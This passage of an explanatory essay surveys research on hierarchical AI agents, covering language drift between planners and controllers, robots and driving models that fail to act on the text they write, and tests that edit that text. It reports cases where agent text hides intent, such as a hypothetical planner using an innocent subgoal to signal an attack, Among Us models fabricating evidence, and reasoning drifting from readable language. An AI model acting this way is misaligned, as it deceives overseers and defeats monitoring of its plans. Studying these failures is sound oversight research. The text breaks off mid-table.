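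In a further experiment, the speaker could only choose from captions that people had written for the correct scene. Every message was therefore fluent and true, but this didn't rule out private meanings. When training also changed the networks that process the pictures, the trained listener succeeded 96% of the time and people 88%. In one case, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat" although Mike had a hat in both scenes, so a person could only guess, but the listener picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence for some other difference, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the image.

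A planner could do the same with its subgoals. Suppose it outputs "send idle peasant to mine" only when it is about to attack, and the controller learns to prepare the army whenever it receives that subgoal. The peasant still goes to the mine, so the text matches part of the behaviour, but someone reading it would miss the attack.

### Freezing one side

Freezing the controller prevents it and the planner from swapping the words' meanings together. In the game with two words, holding θE at 0.6 gives the planner a constant push towards the ordinary meanings, and the planner goes from 0.3 to 1. But the pair then wins only 60% of rounds, because the controller keeps making its original mistakes. When both are trained from the same start, they end up with swapped words and win every round. Ahuja and colleagues accepted the same kind of limit when they froze the controller of their agent in a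 3D world.

Freezing the planner instead wouldn't protect the meanings. With the planner held at 0.3, the controller falls steadily from 0.6 and crosses ½ at t = 0.5, slightly sooner than when both learn. A controller trained with a frozen planner learns whatever meanings that planner uses, which helps if the planner mostly uses words in the ordinary way but otherwise passes on its mistakes.

Lazaridou and colleagues tested a frozen listener that had learned from human captions. With this listener, the rate at which speakers succeeded with people rose from 69% to 75% for the reward-trained speaker with the penalty and from 81% to 86% for the speaker that chose among captions, but fell slightly, from 71% to 68%, for the speaker that learned from captions and reward together. The caption-choosing speaker succeeded with the frozen listener 93% of the time, so it was still better adapted to that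 listener than to people. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) similarly describes how a fixed listener largely prevents drift but still lets the speaker learn to exploit oddities in the listener's responses.

In a two-level agent, freezing the controller preserves a person's ability to override the plan better than their ability to read it. A person who has learned what the commands do can still use them, but the planner may now choose them for other reasons. If walking to the red door gives the agent a view of the key, the planner may output "open the red door" just to get that view. A reader would conclude that the plan is to go through the door.

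### Continuing to imitate people

A controller can keep learning from reward if it also keeps training on human examples. Xu, Wang and Wu tried this in MiniRTS. One version added the cloning loss to the reinforcement learning objective, and another, called RED, alternated between reinforcement learning and cloning. During reinforcement learning, the controller received no commands, so that it could search for the best way to win. Cloning was meant to preserve its response to commands.

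To test this, the researchers had scripts give the controllers good or bad advice about which units to build. RED won 92.6% of games with the best advice and 0.9% with the worst, and the version with the added loss did about the same. Losing almost every game on the worst advice is a good sign in a controller meant to follow commands. A controller trained by reinforcement learning alone won 89.3% with the best advice and 15.9% with the worst. Xu, Wang and Wu call this controller "command-ignorant", which seems too strong given the 73-point difference. With random commands, however, it won 53.3%, nearly as many as with no commands (57.5%), while RED fell from 57.8% with no commands to 29.8% with random ones.

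Including commands in RED's reinforcement learning made things worse, because the controller learned to ignore them. This happened both with random commands and with commands from a model that imitates people. The result makes sense, since following bad commands loses games. In Jacob and colleagues' experiment, the planner was also learning to win, which made its commands more worth following. A controller trained with poor planners may stop responding to commands even if no words swap meanings.

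The people in the recordings won only 47.2% of their games, so copying them closely preserves their mistakes along with their vocabulary. How much to copy is hard to judge from the cloning loss, because a lower loss on held-out recordings didn't reliably mean that the controller predicted people's actions better.

People may not notice the difference either. Thirty student volunteers played with four of the controllers and ranked them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) by how well they followed commands. RED had an average rank of 2.3, and the controller trained by reinforcement learning alone had 2.8.

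### Checking commands against the game

Another remedy is to give each command a definition that a program can check, as Jiang and colleagues did for their table of coloured balls. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) trained a planner and a controller together from scratch in a similar game, MicroRTS. The 16 commands are short labels such as HEAVY and OFFENSE, and a program checks whether the controller fulfils each one within a time limit. If a command's success rate falls below 80%, training gives more weight to following it.

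At the end of training, every command had a success rate of at least 75%. The researchers then froze the controller and changed one command at a time mid-game. When they replaced LIGHT with HEAVY, every new soldier was of the heavy type. When they replaced DEFENSE with OFFENSE, the army didn't advance, although OFFENSE had a success rate of 79%.

The planner only issued OFFENSE once it had an army, and in many of those situations the controller would have met the definition without the command. This kind of check prevents a command from taking on a meaning that fails its definition, but the command can still lose its effect. Leenders and colleagues recommend comparing two commands in the same situation during training, so that a command gets credit only for the difference it makes. Their results come from a single training run.

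### Language models trained together

Newer agents often use language models for both levels, and some train the levels together or in turn. *PilotRL* (2025) first trains a model to write plans and to follow them, then improves both abilities together. The reward in the second stage combines correct formatting with performance on the whole task, so it would not detect two words that had swapped meanings. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) freezes the planner while the controller learns to follow its plans, then trains the planner. The controller therefore learns to interpret plans from the way the frozen planner writes them.

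*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes drift in a version of the game *Among Us*. Four crewmates, all language models, discuss which player is the impostor and then vote. Training rewards winning but penalises the models for departing from the original language model's word choices. When the researchers made this penalty too weak, the models stopped using natural language within a few rounds of training and produced random tokens.

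A stronger penalty didn't prevent private conventions. When all the crewmates trained at once, they sometimes learned to stay silent, so that only the impostor spoke and everyone voted against the speaker. This strategy won nearly every game at first, but it works only if every crewmate follows the rule and the impostor doesn't know it. Sarkar and colleagues fixed the problem by freezing one crewmate so that it couldn't adopt the convention. The others then had to communicate in a way that worked with a non-adapting partner, as a planner would with a frozen controller.

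The final models wrote coherent English and often named the right suspect, but they sometimes made up evidence to persuade the others. The words in these false claims kept their ordinary meanings. None of the remedies for drift addresses such lies, because a lie works only if the listener takes its words in their usual sense.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study the reasoning that a single language model writes before it answers. If x is the question, z the reasoning and y the answer, the probability of an answer is

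π(y|x) = Σ_z π(y|x,z) · π(z|x).

This has the same form as the sum over subgoals, with the reasoning in place of the subgoal. A reward for correct answers depends only on the total, so the reasoning can drift away from human language. Sullivan and Koller prove that such a reward puts no upper limit on this drift, while training on human-written reasoning does. One of their models, trained by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, wrote about the cost of a dog while calculating the cost of grooming the dog.

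Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the best achievable reward, and they conclude that the most capable models will inevitably become harder to read. The proof doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. A model that never makes the mistakes people make counts as having drifted, even if its reasoning is clear. They acknowledge that the answers alone can account for the drift in this proof. They argue that if a model gave a correct answer after human-like but wrong reasoning, the words in its reasoning must have changed meaning, but a model could also reason better in plain English.

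Sullivan and Koller's experiments give more direct evidence, though on a small scale. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, either by reinforcement learning or on human-written solutions, with five runs of each. Other language models then tried to guess the final answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For two of the models, reinforcement learning made the reasoning harder to follow. The third model's reasoning stayed about as readable, but that model could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. With only three models and one set of problems, other differences between the models could also explain the result.

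The two models that drifted also drifted differently in each run. Copies trained by reinforcement learning on the same problems were worse at following each other's reasoning than copies trained on human solutions. If planners and controllers also drift differently in each run, a person who has learned one agent's odd vocabulary may have to learn a new one after the next training run.

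## Does the agent carry out the subgoal it states?

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce a failure of text-action alignment with the example of a robot arm that has to put the alphabet soup and the butter in a basket. The robot writes "Now I need to pick up the soup", but then grasps the cream cheese. The stated subgoal is correct and the words have their ordinary meaning, so a person reading along would have no reason to step in until the gripper reached the wrong object. They try to prevent this failure while the robot is running.

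### Correct plans, wrong actions

Their robot uses one model that alternates between text and movement. The model started as π0, the predecessor of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, and was trained on demonstrations that Google's Gemini had divided into subtasks. It writes out the whole plan, the steps it has completed, and the next step, then produces movements until it switches back to text.

Let ℓ be the text of the next step and o the camera images that follow. A function R(o,ℓ) measures whether the images satisfy the subgoal, much like Jiang and colleagues' checking program Ψ. Wu and colleagues want to minimise

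L = −E[R(o,ℓ)],

where E is the average over the movements the model might produce and their possible results. They call a poor score a lack of "embodied CoT faithfulness" (CoT stands for chain of thought). But R depends only on the outcome, so it measures alignment and not faithfulness.

Ordinary training doesn't optimise R. The model learns both the text and the movements by behaviour cloning, with equal weight on each, and training doesn't check whether the model's movements achieve what its text describes. On ten tasks from LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of simulated household tasks, the model trained only on those ten wrote correct plans 100% of the time but failed about 8% of attempts. Wu and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the movements.

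### Trying ten actions in simulation

In their remedy, the model writes a subtask and then generates ten movement sequences for it, with no change to the model's weights. The sequences differ because the model produces movements partly at random. One might grasp the cream cheese, another might knock the soup over, and a third might lift the soup.

Each sequence runs in its own copy of the simulator until the model is ready to write the next step. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, then uses an image from the start of the episode and images of the predicted result to check whether the result fits the subtask. The robot uses the first sequence that passes, without waiting for the others.

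The table gives success rates for robots trained on the largest of three datasets, with 50 attempts at each task:

| Test | No written plan | Written plan | Written plan, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 91% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 28% | 25% | 45% |
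| New combinations of familiar steps | 16% | 38% | 53% |

(The paper's own summary gives 89% instead of 91% for familiar tasks with a written plan, but its ten per-task rates average 91%.)

The check helped in every row. Since the text and the weights were the same for all ten sequences, the robot must often have been able to do what it had written but produced the wrong movement first. The check can't help if all ten sequences fail. When the task was to put the milk and the butter in the basket, the check raised success only from 0% to 4%, while the robot without written plans succeeded 24% of the time. After training on the smallest dataset, the check lowered success on new combinations from 18% to 16%.

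These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the simulator that predicts each outcome is an exact copy of the world the robot acts in. In effect, the robot gets up to ten attempts at each subtask and keeps one that worked. Those extra attempts would raise its score even if it always reached for the right object and only sometimes fumbled the grasp. Wu and colleagues show examples of both wrong subtasks and clumsy execution, but they don't report how much of the gain came from correcting each.

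A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and errors in either could lead it to carry out a bad movement. Checking ten sequences instead of one also raised the average computing time per step from 147 to 347 milliseconds. Each GPT-4o query takes far longer than that average, at 7 to 10 seconds, so a real robot would probably have to pause at every new subtask. GPT-4o also sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object, which is a serious weakness when the subtask is to pick something up.

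### Training words and actions to match

Another approach is to train the agent for alignment between its language and its actions. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of an arm pushing coloured blocks, from the LanguageTable dataset. A typical goal is "put all the blocks in a vertical line", and people have captioned the steps with sentences such as "move the green circle near to the green star".

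The researchers first train a scoring model on these captions. The model turns a sentence into one vector and a camera image with a short movement into another. Training makes the two vectors similar if the sentence matches the movement and dissimilar if it doesn't, so their similarity can serve as an alignment score for new pairs.

The robot has a separate planner and controller. For each scene, the two produce several pairs of sentences and movements, and the scoring model picks the pairs that match best and worst. The planner then trains to prefer the sentence from the best pair. The controller doesn't change, so training only changes the sentences to match the movements. If the controller always pushes the green star, even when the task calls for the circle, the planner could improve its score by writing "push the green star", which would describe the movement more accurately but still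 be the wrong step for the task.

After this training, the planner's sentences shared fewer words with the human captions than those of a planner trained on captions alone, and ROUGE, a standard overlap score, fell from 0.41 to 0.30. The average error of the movements relative to the recordings hardly changed, going from 0.164 to 0.163. Wulff and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as training on captions and could make costly annotation unnecessary.

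The evidence that the robot carries out the subgoal it states is weak. Both measures compare the robot with the recordings, and neither compares its sentences with its movements, which was the point of the method. The movements also matched the recorded ones poorly, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 means no relation. The researchers report no task success rate. Both the scoring model and the initial planner had already learned from human captions.

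*From Reasoning to Action* (2026) does compare a robot's text with its movements. The robot's reasoning trace specifies a movement and a target point in the image, and extra training objectives reward actions that match them. The average position error fell from 0.40 to 0.17 cm, and the distance from the target point fell from 6.0 to 0.5 pixels. The gripper matched its specified state 92% of the time, up from 70%. These results are much better evidence that the robot's actions match its text, at least for small movements. A robot that follows its trace accurately can still reach the wrong object if the trace specifies the wrong target.

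### What happens when the instruction changes

Benchmarks test the controller more directly by giving it an instruction, as a planner would, and then changing the sentence or the scene. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", and the robots still tended to go for the soup. They were ignoring the words, which is also why they had seemed to cope well with rewording.

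Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested whether π0.5 follows new instructions in familiar scenes. π0.5 completed 97% of the LIBERO tasks it had trained on. When the researchers kept the scenes but asked for a different task that was possible in them, it touched the right object in 31% of attempts and completed the new task in 13%. In 61%, it completed the old task instead.

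One explanation is that each training scene went with only one or a few tasks, so the robot rarely needed the sentence. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, designed their training to prevent this, with up to 16 tasks starting from the same scene. They also scored intent (whether the robot went for the right target in the right way) separately from execution. These are π0.5's intent scores:

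| What the instruction tests | Familiar | Objects swapped | Words recombined | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations, such as "to the left of" | 99% | 46% | 58% | 45% |
| Colour, size and shape | 100% | 78% | 32% | 34% |
| Path and final orientation | 85% | 67% | 30% | 43% |
| Order, negation and conditions | 84% | 34% | 34% | 23% |

π0.5 had the highest average of the nine models. In a small trial on a real robot, it succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from its training and 6 of 40 with new ones, though the new instructions also involved different tasks.

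Newer models may do better. Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, and it followed far more of the instructions than π0.5 did. It also did much better with unusual requests such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". The researchers credit its varied training data. Guo and colleagues tested π0.7's predecessors after training them on 3,750 episodes from their own scenes, so their results are better evidence about narrowly trained robots than about the best available ones.

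### Why the robot grasps the wrong thing

A robot may fail at a correct subgoal because it lacks the skill, misunderstands the words, or relies on the scene instead of the text. The success rate doesn't show which of these is the cause, but some of the experiments do.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *From Intention to Execution* that robots run by models like π0 usually identify what to do but fail to do it. On 50 simulated tasks, their version of π0 moved the gripper close to the right object in 84.5% of attempts, grasped it in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%.

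That may be too generous, because an attempt counted as having the right intention if the gripper came near the object at any moment, and the simplest scenes contained only the object to move and its destination. The robot scored 99% in those scenes, but only 39% when there were other objects around and the instruction took some common sense to interpret.

Guo and colleagues found hardly any gap between intent and execution. π0.5 averaged 56% for intent and 53% for execution, so it could usually make the movement once it had chosen the right target. The researchers had deliberately used simple objects and movements from the training data. The number of failures caused by lack of skill therefore depends a lot on how difficult the movements are.

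Their results also show that a robot can respond to a sentence without following its meaning. π0.5's average intent score fell from 56% to 12% when the instruction was empty, so its behavior clearly depended on the text. But π0's score on spatial relations fell from 98% to 0% when the researchers swapped the objects and left the instruction unchanged. It seems to have learned the sentence as a label for a particular movement and repeated that movement after the swap.

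A vision-language model that understands the scene better doesn't necessarily fix this. Guo and colleagues asked two models 20 questions about the objects in a scene. The model inside π0.5 answered three correctly, and the original Qwen3-VL answered 19. Yet a robot built on Qwen3-VL had an intent score of only 6% in that scene with the objects in new places.

Reliance on the scene is easiest to spot when a robot succeeds without any instruction. The models π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT completed 52% and 69% of the standard LIBERO tasks without instructions. *LangForce* (2026) reports a similar result on 24 kitchen tasks, where a robot trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and one trained with them succeeded 47.8% of the time.

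When Fang, Feng and colleagues also removed the object that the robot was used to handling, π0.5's success rate with the same new instructions rose from 24% to 54% on one group of tasks. In many of these cases, the robot had evidently understood the instruction well enough and had the skill to follow it, but had gone for the familiar object instead.

They propose a remedy for this problem. The system computes one action with the instruction, a(ℓ), and one without it, a(0), then exaggerates the difference:

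a = a(0) + ω · (a(ℓ) − a(0)).

Setting ω above 1 gives the instruction more influence. With ω = 1.5 and a separately trained model for a(0), π0.5's success rate on the new tasks rose from 13% to 22%, and it completed the old task in 36% of attempts, down from 61%.

Guo and colleagues tried a similar method on their own scenes, and it made π0.5 worse. Even on familiar tasks, π0.5's intent score fell from 94% to 56% at a setting of 1.2. They suggest that a(0) is little more than a guess when a scene allows many tasks, so exaggerating the difference mostly adds noise. The method seems to help only when the robot has a strong habit to correct.

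### What a supervisor can infer

If the text correctly names the soup, a supervisor knows that the planner has chosen a suitable next step, but not whether the robot will pick up the soup. The text is a fairly good guide to what the robot will do on a familiar task in a familiar arrangement, but a much poorer one after someone has rearranged the table. In *WatchAct* (2026), robots struggled even when the researchers gave them correct plans.

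Small error rates also compound over a plan. A controller that carries out 95% of correct subgoals would complete an eight-step plan only about 66% of the time, if failures are independent and it can't recover from them.

The details of a sentence deserve less trust than the object it names. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a second model supplement the overall task with an instruction for each small step. This lowered success by 12 to 17 points for all five controllers they tested, which had mostly learned from one label per demonstration. Some of the added instructions may have been wrong, but training on a sentence for each segment nearly eliminated the loss. After this training, the share of tests in which the robots moved in the direction a correction specified also rose from 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance, to 84%.

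The improvement didn't extend to other details. When told to grasp a carrot by its green or orange end, the retrained robots chose the correct end in only 35% of successful attempts. When told which side to approach from because of a transparent barrier, they passed over the barrier every time they reached their goal. A supervisor who read "Grasp the carrot by the green end" could therefore infer that the robot was probably going for the carrot, but not which end it would grasp.

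Someone therefore has to watch what the robot does, and a single mistake won't reveal its cause. If the robot grasps the cream cheese out of habit, moving the cream cheese out of reach may work better than repeating the command. If it has misunderstood "soup", a different description or a command that points to a position in the image might help. If it reaches for the soup and drops it, the wording of the command probably isn't the problem.

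How soon the supervisor notices the mistake also matters, because robots have trouble following a new instruction when they are partway through the wrong task, as *RoboThink* (2026) notes. Once the gripper has closed on the cream cheese, "pick up the soup" may no longer work, and the supervisor may first have to get the robot to put the cream cheese down.

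## Does changing the text change the action?

A robot that writes "pick up the soup" and then picks up the soup might have done so regardless of the text. The soup may be the only object within reach, or the one the robot handled most often in training. Comparing the text with the movement can't rule this out, so someone has to change the text, keep everything else the same, and see whether the movement changes to match.

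### Two routes from the image to the action

Most robots and cars that write before they act have two routes from what they observe to what they do:

```
image and task  ──>  text  ──>  action
image and task  ─────────────>  action
```

The lower route is a *bypass*. The controller computes π(a|o,ℓ,g), where o is the image, ℓ the overall task and g the text. When o and ℓ are enough to predict the demonstrated movement, behaviour cloning can produce a controller that does much the same thing for every g. The text can still match the action, because both come from the same image and task.

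Text and action can agree very often even when changing the text would not change the action. Suppose a car meets red and green lights equally often, and replacing "stop" with "go" in its text has no effect on its driving. The text names the right response 95% of the time, the driving is right 95% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. Text and driving then agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases.

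A controller that receives only the command has nothing else to act on. In Jacob and colleagues' two-word game, the controller could only guess if it ignored the message. A robot arm needs more than the command, because "pick up the soup" doesn't tell it where the soup is. Hi Robot, π0.5 and Chen and colleagues' steerable robot withhold the overall task from the controller. This removes one way to bypass the command, but the controller still sees the images.

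### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning *functional* if it improves performance and *faithful* if it reflects the process that selects the action. A model can have one without the other. Training a model to describe traffic might improve how it drives a car even if it doesn't use its descriptions on the road. Conversely, a model that always acts on its descriptions will drive through a red light if it describes the light as green.

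Their definition of faithfulness is about what happens when someone changes the text. The text has three stages: a description of the scene (z₁), a reason for a manoeuvre (z₂) and the manoeuvre itself (z₃), such as "lane keeping" or "turn right". Suppose someone replaces stage k with different text z′ₖ, written do(zₖ = z′ₖ). The model is faithful if

p(a | do(zₖ = z′ₖ), o, earlier stages) = E[p(a | z₃)],

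where E is the average over the later stages that the model would write after the replacement. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the planned path has to turn right, even if the image would have led the car to stay in its lane.

Taken literally, this requirement is too strict, because the right-hand side omits the image o. A path that depended only on the words "turn right" couldn't follow the kerb. In a workable version, the text would determine which manoeuvre the car makes, and the image would determine how the car makes it. This is close to causal dependence. Even this version may be undesirable in an emergency, when a car should brake for a child regardless of its text.

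Foutter and colleagues first compared two versions of Alpamayo, an NVIDIA driving model that writes a one-sentence reason and then plans a path. One version had been trained only to imitate demonstrations, and the other had also been trained with reinforcement learning. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each text fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the one the human driver took.

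Reinforcement learning improved the car's sideways position most reliably in scenes where it also improved the text. But the path often improved when the text was equally poor in both versions of the model, and even when the annotator preferred the older version's text. Foutter and colleagues call the link between text quality and driving inconclusive, which seems right given that one annotator's 200 judgments were spread across several categories. The comparison also can't show whether the text influences the path, because reinforcement learning may have taught the model to drive better given the same text.

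### Training the text to be consistent

Testing the definition requires changing the text, which the researchers consider impractical to build into training. They instead trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, as a critic. It checks five pairs for consistency: image and description, description and reason, reason and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and path, and reason and path. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the critic's training examples. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair.

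They then used reinforcement learning to train a driving model of their own, with the reward

R = −(path error) + Σ log c(u,v),

where c(u,v) is the critic's estimate of the probability that u and v are consistent. They also gave a reward for keeping to the three-stage format. A pair that the critic considers 90% likely to be consistent costs the model about 0.1, and a pair at 10% costs it 2.3.

The model trained on about 100,000 scenes from the United States, and the researchers tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. After reinforcement learning with the critic, it passed all five checks in 61.4% of cases, up from 27.7% before. A version rewarded only for its path passed in 43.4% of cases, and one rewarded for reasoning like an expert's passed in 57.5%. The version trained with the critic had a path error about 4% larger than the version trained on the path alone.

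Gemini labelled the critic's training data and also scored these results, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce outputs that Gemini scores highly. For a separate test, Gemini edited hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist into 66 scenes. Foutter and colleagues report that their model responded properly in both text and path 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo 1.5, or in about five scenes compared with about three.

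A model can pass all five checks and still use the bypass, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a car approaches a red light, its text correctly describes the light and gives it as the reason to stop, and the car stops. Every pair is consistent, but if the car would also have stopped with "the light is green, proceed" in its text, the explanation had no effect on the stop. Training with the critic doesn't show whether the text affects the path either, since the reward rises whether the path comes to follow the text or the text gets better at predicting the path.

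A model that fails a check may still be faithful. The researchers argue that a faithful model would always pass, but this assumes that it never misreads the scene. A car might mistake a red light for a green one, write that the light is green, and drive on for that reason. It would fail the first check even though its text correctly explains why it drove on.

One comparison model was trained with swapped text. It passed the checks in 43.9% of cases, hardly more often than the version trained on the path alone. But these checks can't measure how much the path depends on the text, which is what the swapping was supposed to improve.

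### Editing what a driving model writes

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, replaced the text of driving models in a simulator. They first reinserted each model's own text using the same procedure. The predicted path did not change, so the procedure itself has no effect.

The model ORION looked the most trustworthy, since what it wrote about speeding up or slowing down matched its driving in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation and the distance. But its driving didn't depend on the meaning of the text. When researchers inserted a passage that had originally accompanied braking, the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds fell by 0.44 metres. It fell by 0.43 metres when they put the same words in random order, and by 0.85 metres when they inserted only the word "depicts", repeated many times.

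Alpamayo 1.5 matched its own text less often, but its plans responded to the text's content. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian or a stopped car shortened the distance it planned to travel in two seconds by 0.35 to 0.39 metres, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Camera input limited this effect: when a stopped car was actually in its lane, the text made no difference to its braking. The text could still outweigh the cameras when the obstacle was a pedestrian near the kerb, who takes up less of the image. The simulator looks unlike the real roads in Alpamayo's training data, which probably weakens its vision, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper limit.

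In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on scenes from real roads. Because a model may react a little to any new wording, they measured how far the path moved when the text's meaning changed and subtracted how far it moved when the text was only paraphrased. They then divided the result by how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

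In ORION and another model, AutoVLA, changing the meaning of the text had an average effect of only 3.3% on this scale, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had an effect of 15.7%. These models seem to depend on the text being there, but only slightly on its meaning. In Alpamayo 1.5, changes of meaning had effects of 14.5% to 19.5%. Manalu and colleagues call this weak coupling. That may be too harsh, because blanking the cameras also removes the lanes and the bends, so even a car that always made the manoeuvre in its text could score well below 100%.

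They also compared unedited text with the path that came with it. When AutoVLA wrote "left" or "right", the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. For Alpamayo 1.5, it did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance. This may be partly because Alpamayo often writes about a slight nudge around an obstacle, and on a bend the car's final position depends mostly on the road. Still, an observer could predict AutoVLA's direction from its text but would have little success changing its path by editing the text, while for Alpamayo 1.5 editing the text works better than using it to predict the path.

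Both groups found that the text had more influence in Alpamayo 1.5 than in the earlier Alpamayo R1, which had no reinforcement learning. This is consistent with Foutter and colleagues' comparison, because text can gain influence without becoming more accurate. Reinforcement learning may not be the whole cause, since the newer model also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

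### Repairing a wrong instruction

If an action depends on the text, correct text should be able to make up for a mistake elsewhere. Trinh and colleagues tested this with DeepThinkVLA, a robot model that writes a few sentences every ten steps and then computes its next ten movements from the image, the instruction and those sentences. They used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks in the same scene. The tasks include turning on the stove, opening a drawer and putting the bowl on the plate, and the image doesn't show which one the robot should do.

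The researchers made the instruction wrong by replacing the names of objects, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". In one condition, the robot wrote its reasoning from this instruction. In another, it received the same wrong instruction, but the researchers replaced its reasoning with what it would have written for the right instruction and the current image. Each condition had 600 episodes:

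| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success at the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Written from the right instruction | 97.3% |
| Wrong | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Written from the right instruction | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of success. The intended task appeared only in the reasoning, so the robot must have used the reasoning's content. Success rose on all ten tasks, but by very different amounts. It went from 3% to 90% for turning on the stove and from 0% to 10% for putting the wine bottle on the rack.

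That left a gap of 38.0 points to the result with the right instruction. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points before the experiment, and they report that they were wrong. The wrong instruction may have kept some influence of its own, or the two conflicting texts may have confused the robot. The replacement procedure, which the researchers checked at only one moment of one episode, may also have done some harm. The 47.8 points combine the benefits of adding correct text and removing wrong text. Running the wrong instruction with no reasoning would separate the two.

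When the instruction and the reasoning conflict, which one a robot follows depends on the model. Trinh and colleagues cite earlier work in which another robot model, GraspVLA, received an instruction for one task and reasoning for a different one. It completed the task in the reasoning 94% of the time and never completed the task in the instruction.

The gap is a reason for someone correcting DeepThinkVLA to change the instruction as well as the reasoning. Zawalski and colleagues' robot had the right instruction throughout, and its success rate rose from 32% to 80% after people corrected its reasoning. When a robot's actions depend on the text, people can fix failures by correcting it, but wrong text can also make the robot fail at something it would otherwise have done.

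### When better text improves behaviour

Correct text doesn't guarantee a correct action. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked driving models what in a scene was affecting the car, and what would happen if it changed. Across models, the accuracy of the answers was not statistically related to the accuracy of the driving paths. But the models differ in many other ways, so we can learn little about any one of them from this comparison.

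Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, improved the text of a single driving model without changing the model. A second model reads the text as the driving model writes it and estimates the chance that the finished text will be correct. To train this second model, the researchers collected scenes in which the driving model contradicted itself across several attempts, and had a vision-language model label each attempt.

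If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system adjusts the choice of the next word. Let π(w) be the probability the driving model gives to word w, g(w) the second model's score for continuing with that word, and ḡ the average score of the ten likeliest words. The new probability is proportional to

π(w) · exp(β(g(w) − ḡ)).

The researchers set β to 15 for driving, so a word that scores 0.1 above average becomes about 4.5 times as likely relative to a word with an average score.

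In Alpamayo 1.5, this raised the share of correct texts from 75.9% to 90.0%. Karnik and colleagues then ran the model in a simulator on 888 driving clips. On the 300 hardest, the number of runs with a collision fell from 46 (15.3%) to 32 (10.7%), a 30.4% reduction. Across all 888 clips, collisions fell from 144 to 136, which could be chance. The 588 easier clips therefore had six more collisions than before, so any benefit seems to be limited to difficult scenes.

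The researchers defined the hard clips as those on which the unmodified model had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. Because these clips were chosen for a bad result, some improvement on a second run was likely. But the researchers also had the model write four texts and used the best one. This raised correctness to 85.9% and didn't change the collision rate on the same 300 clips. A second run therefore doesn't seem to explain the fall in collisions, and a smaller gain in correctness wasn't enough to produce it.

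Some evidence also suggests that the car followed the new text. Statements about braking more than doubled on the hard clips, and the total slowing after those statements nearly tripled. In one scene, the model had written that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the car was turning left. When the researchers substituted text about stopping for the yellow arrow, the car slowed down.

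The same method also made DeepThinkVLA's text more accurate. Its statements about whether it was holding an object went from 69.3% to 90.2% correct, and its choices of what to do next went from 68.8% to 85.9%. The new text turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, so the task success rate barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%.

The robot often didn't follow its own original text. When that text said to grasp or release something, the gripper moved the right way during the next ten steps 9% of the time, moved the wrong way 15% of the time, and hardly moved the rest of the time. With the improved text, it moved the right way 14% of the time.

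Those figures probably overstate how often the robot departs from its text, because it may write "grasp the moka pot" while its arm is still moving toward the pot. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, point out that one step in the text can cover many short sequences of movement, so it gives little guidance on what the robot should do at a given moment. They replace the text with learned vectors and leave out a shortcut that would let the robot produce individual movements without using them. Their robots did better than π0.5, but a person can't read or edit the vectors.

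Timing doesn't explain everything, though. When DeepThinkVLA's text said to release an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

### Two results for the same robot model

Replacing DeepThinkVLA's text made a large difference in one study and almost none in the other, but the studies gave it different jobs:

| | Trinh and colleagues | Karnik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
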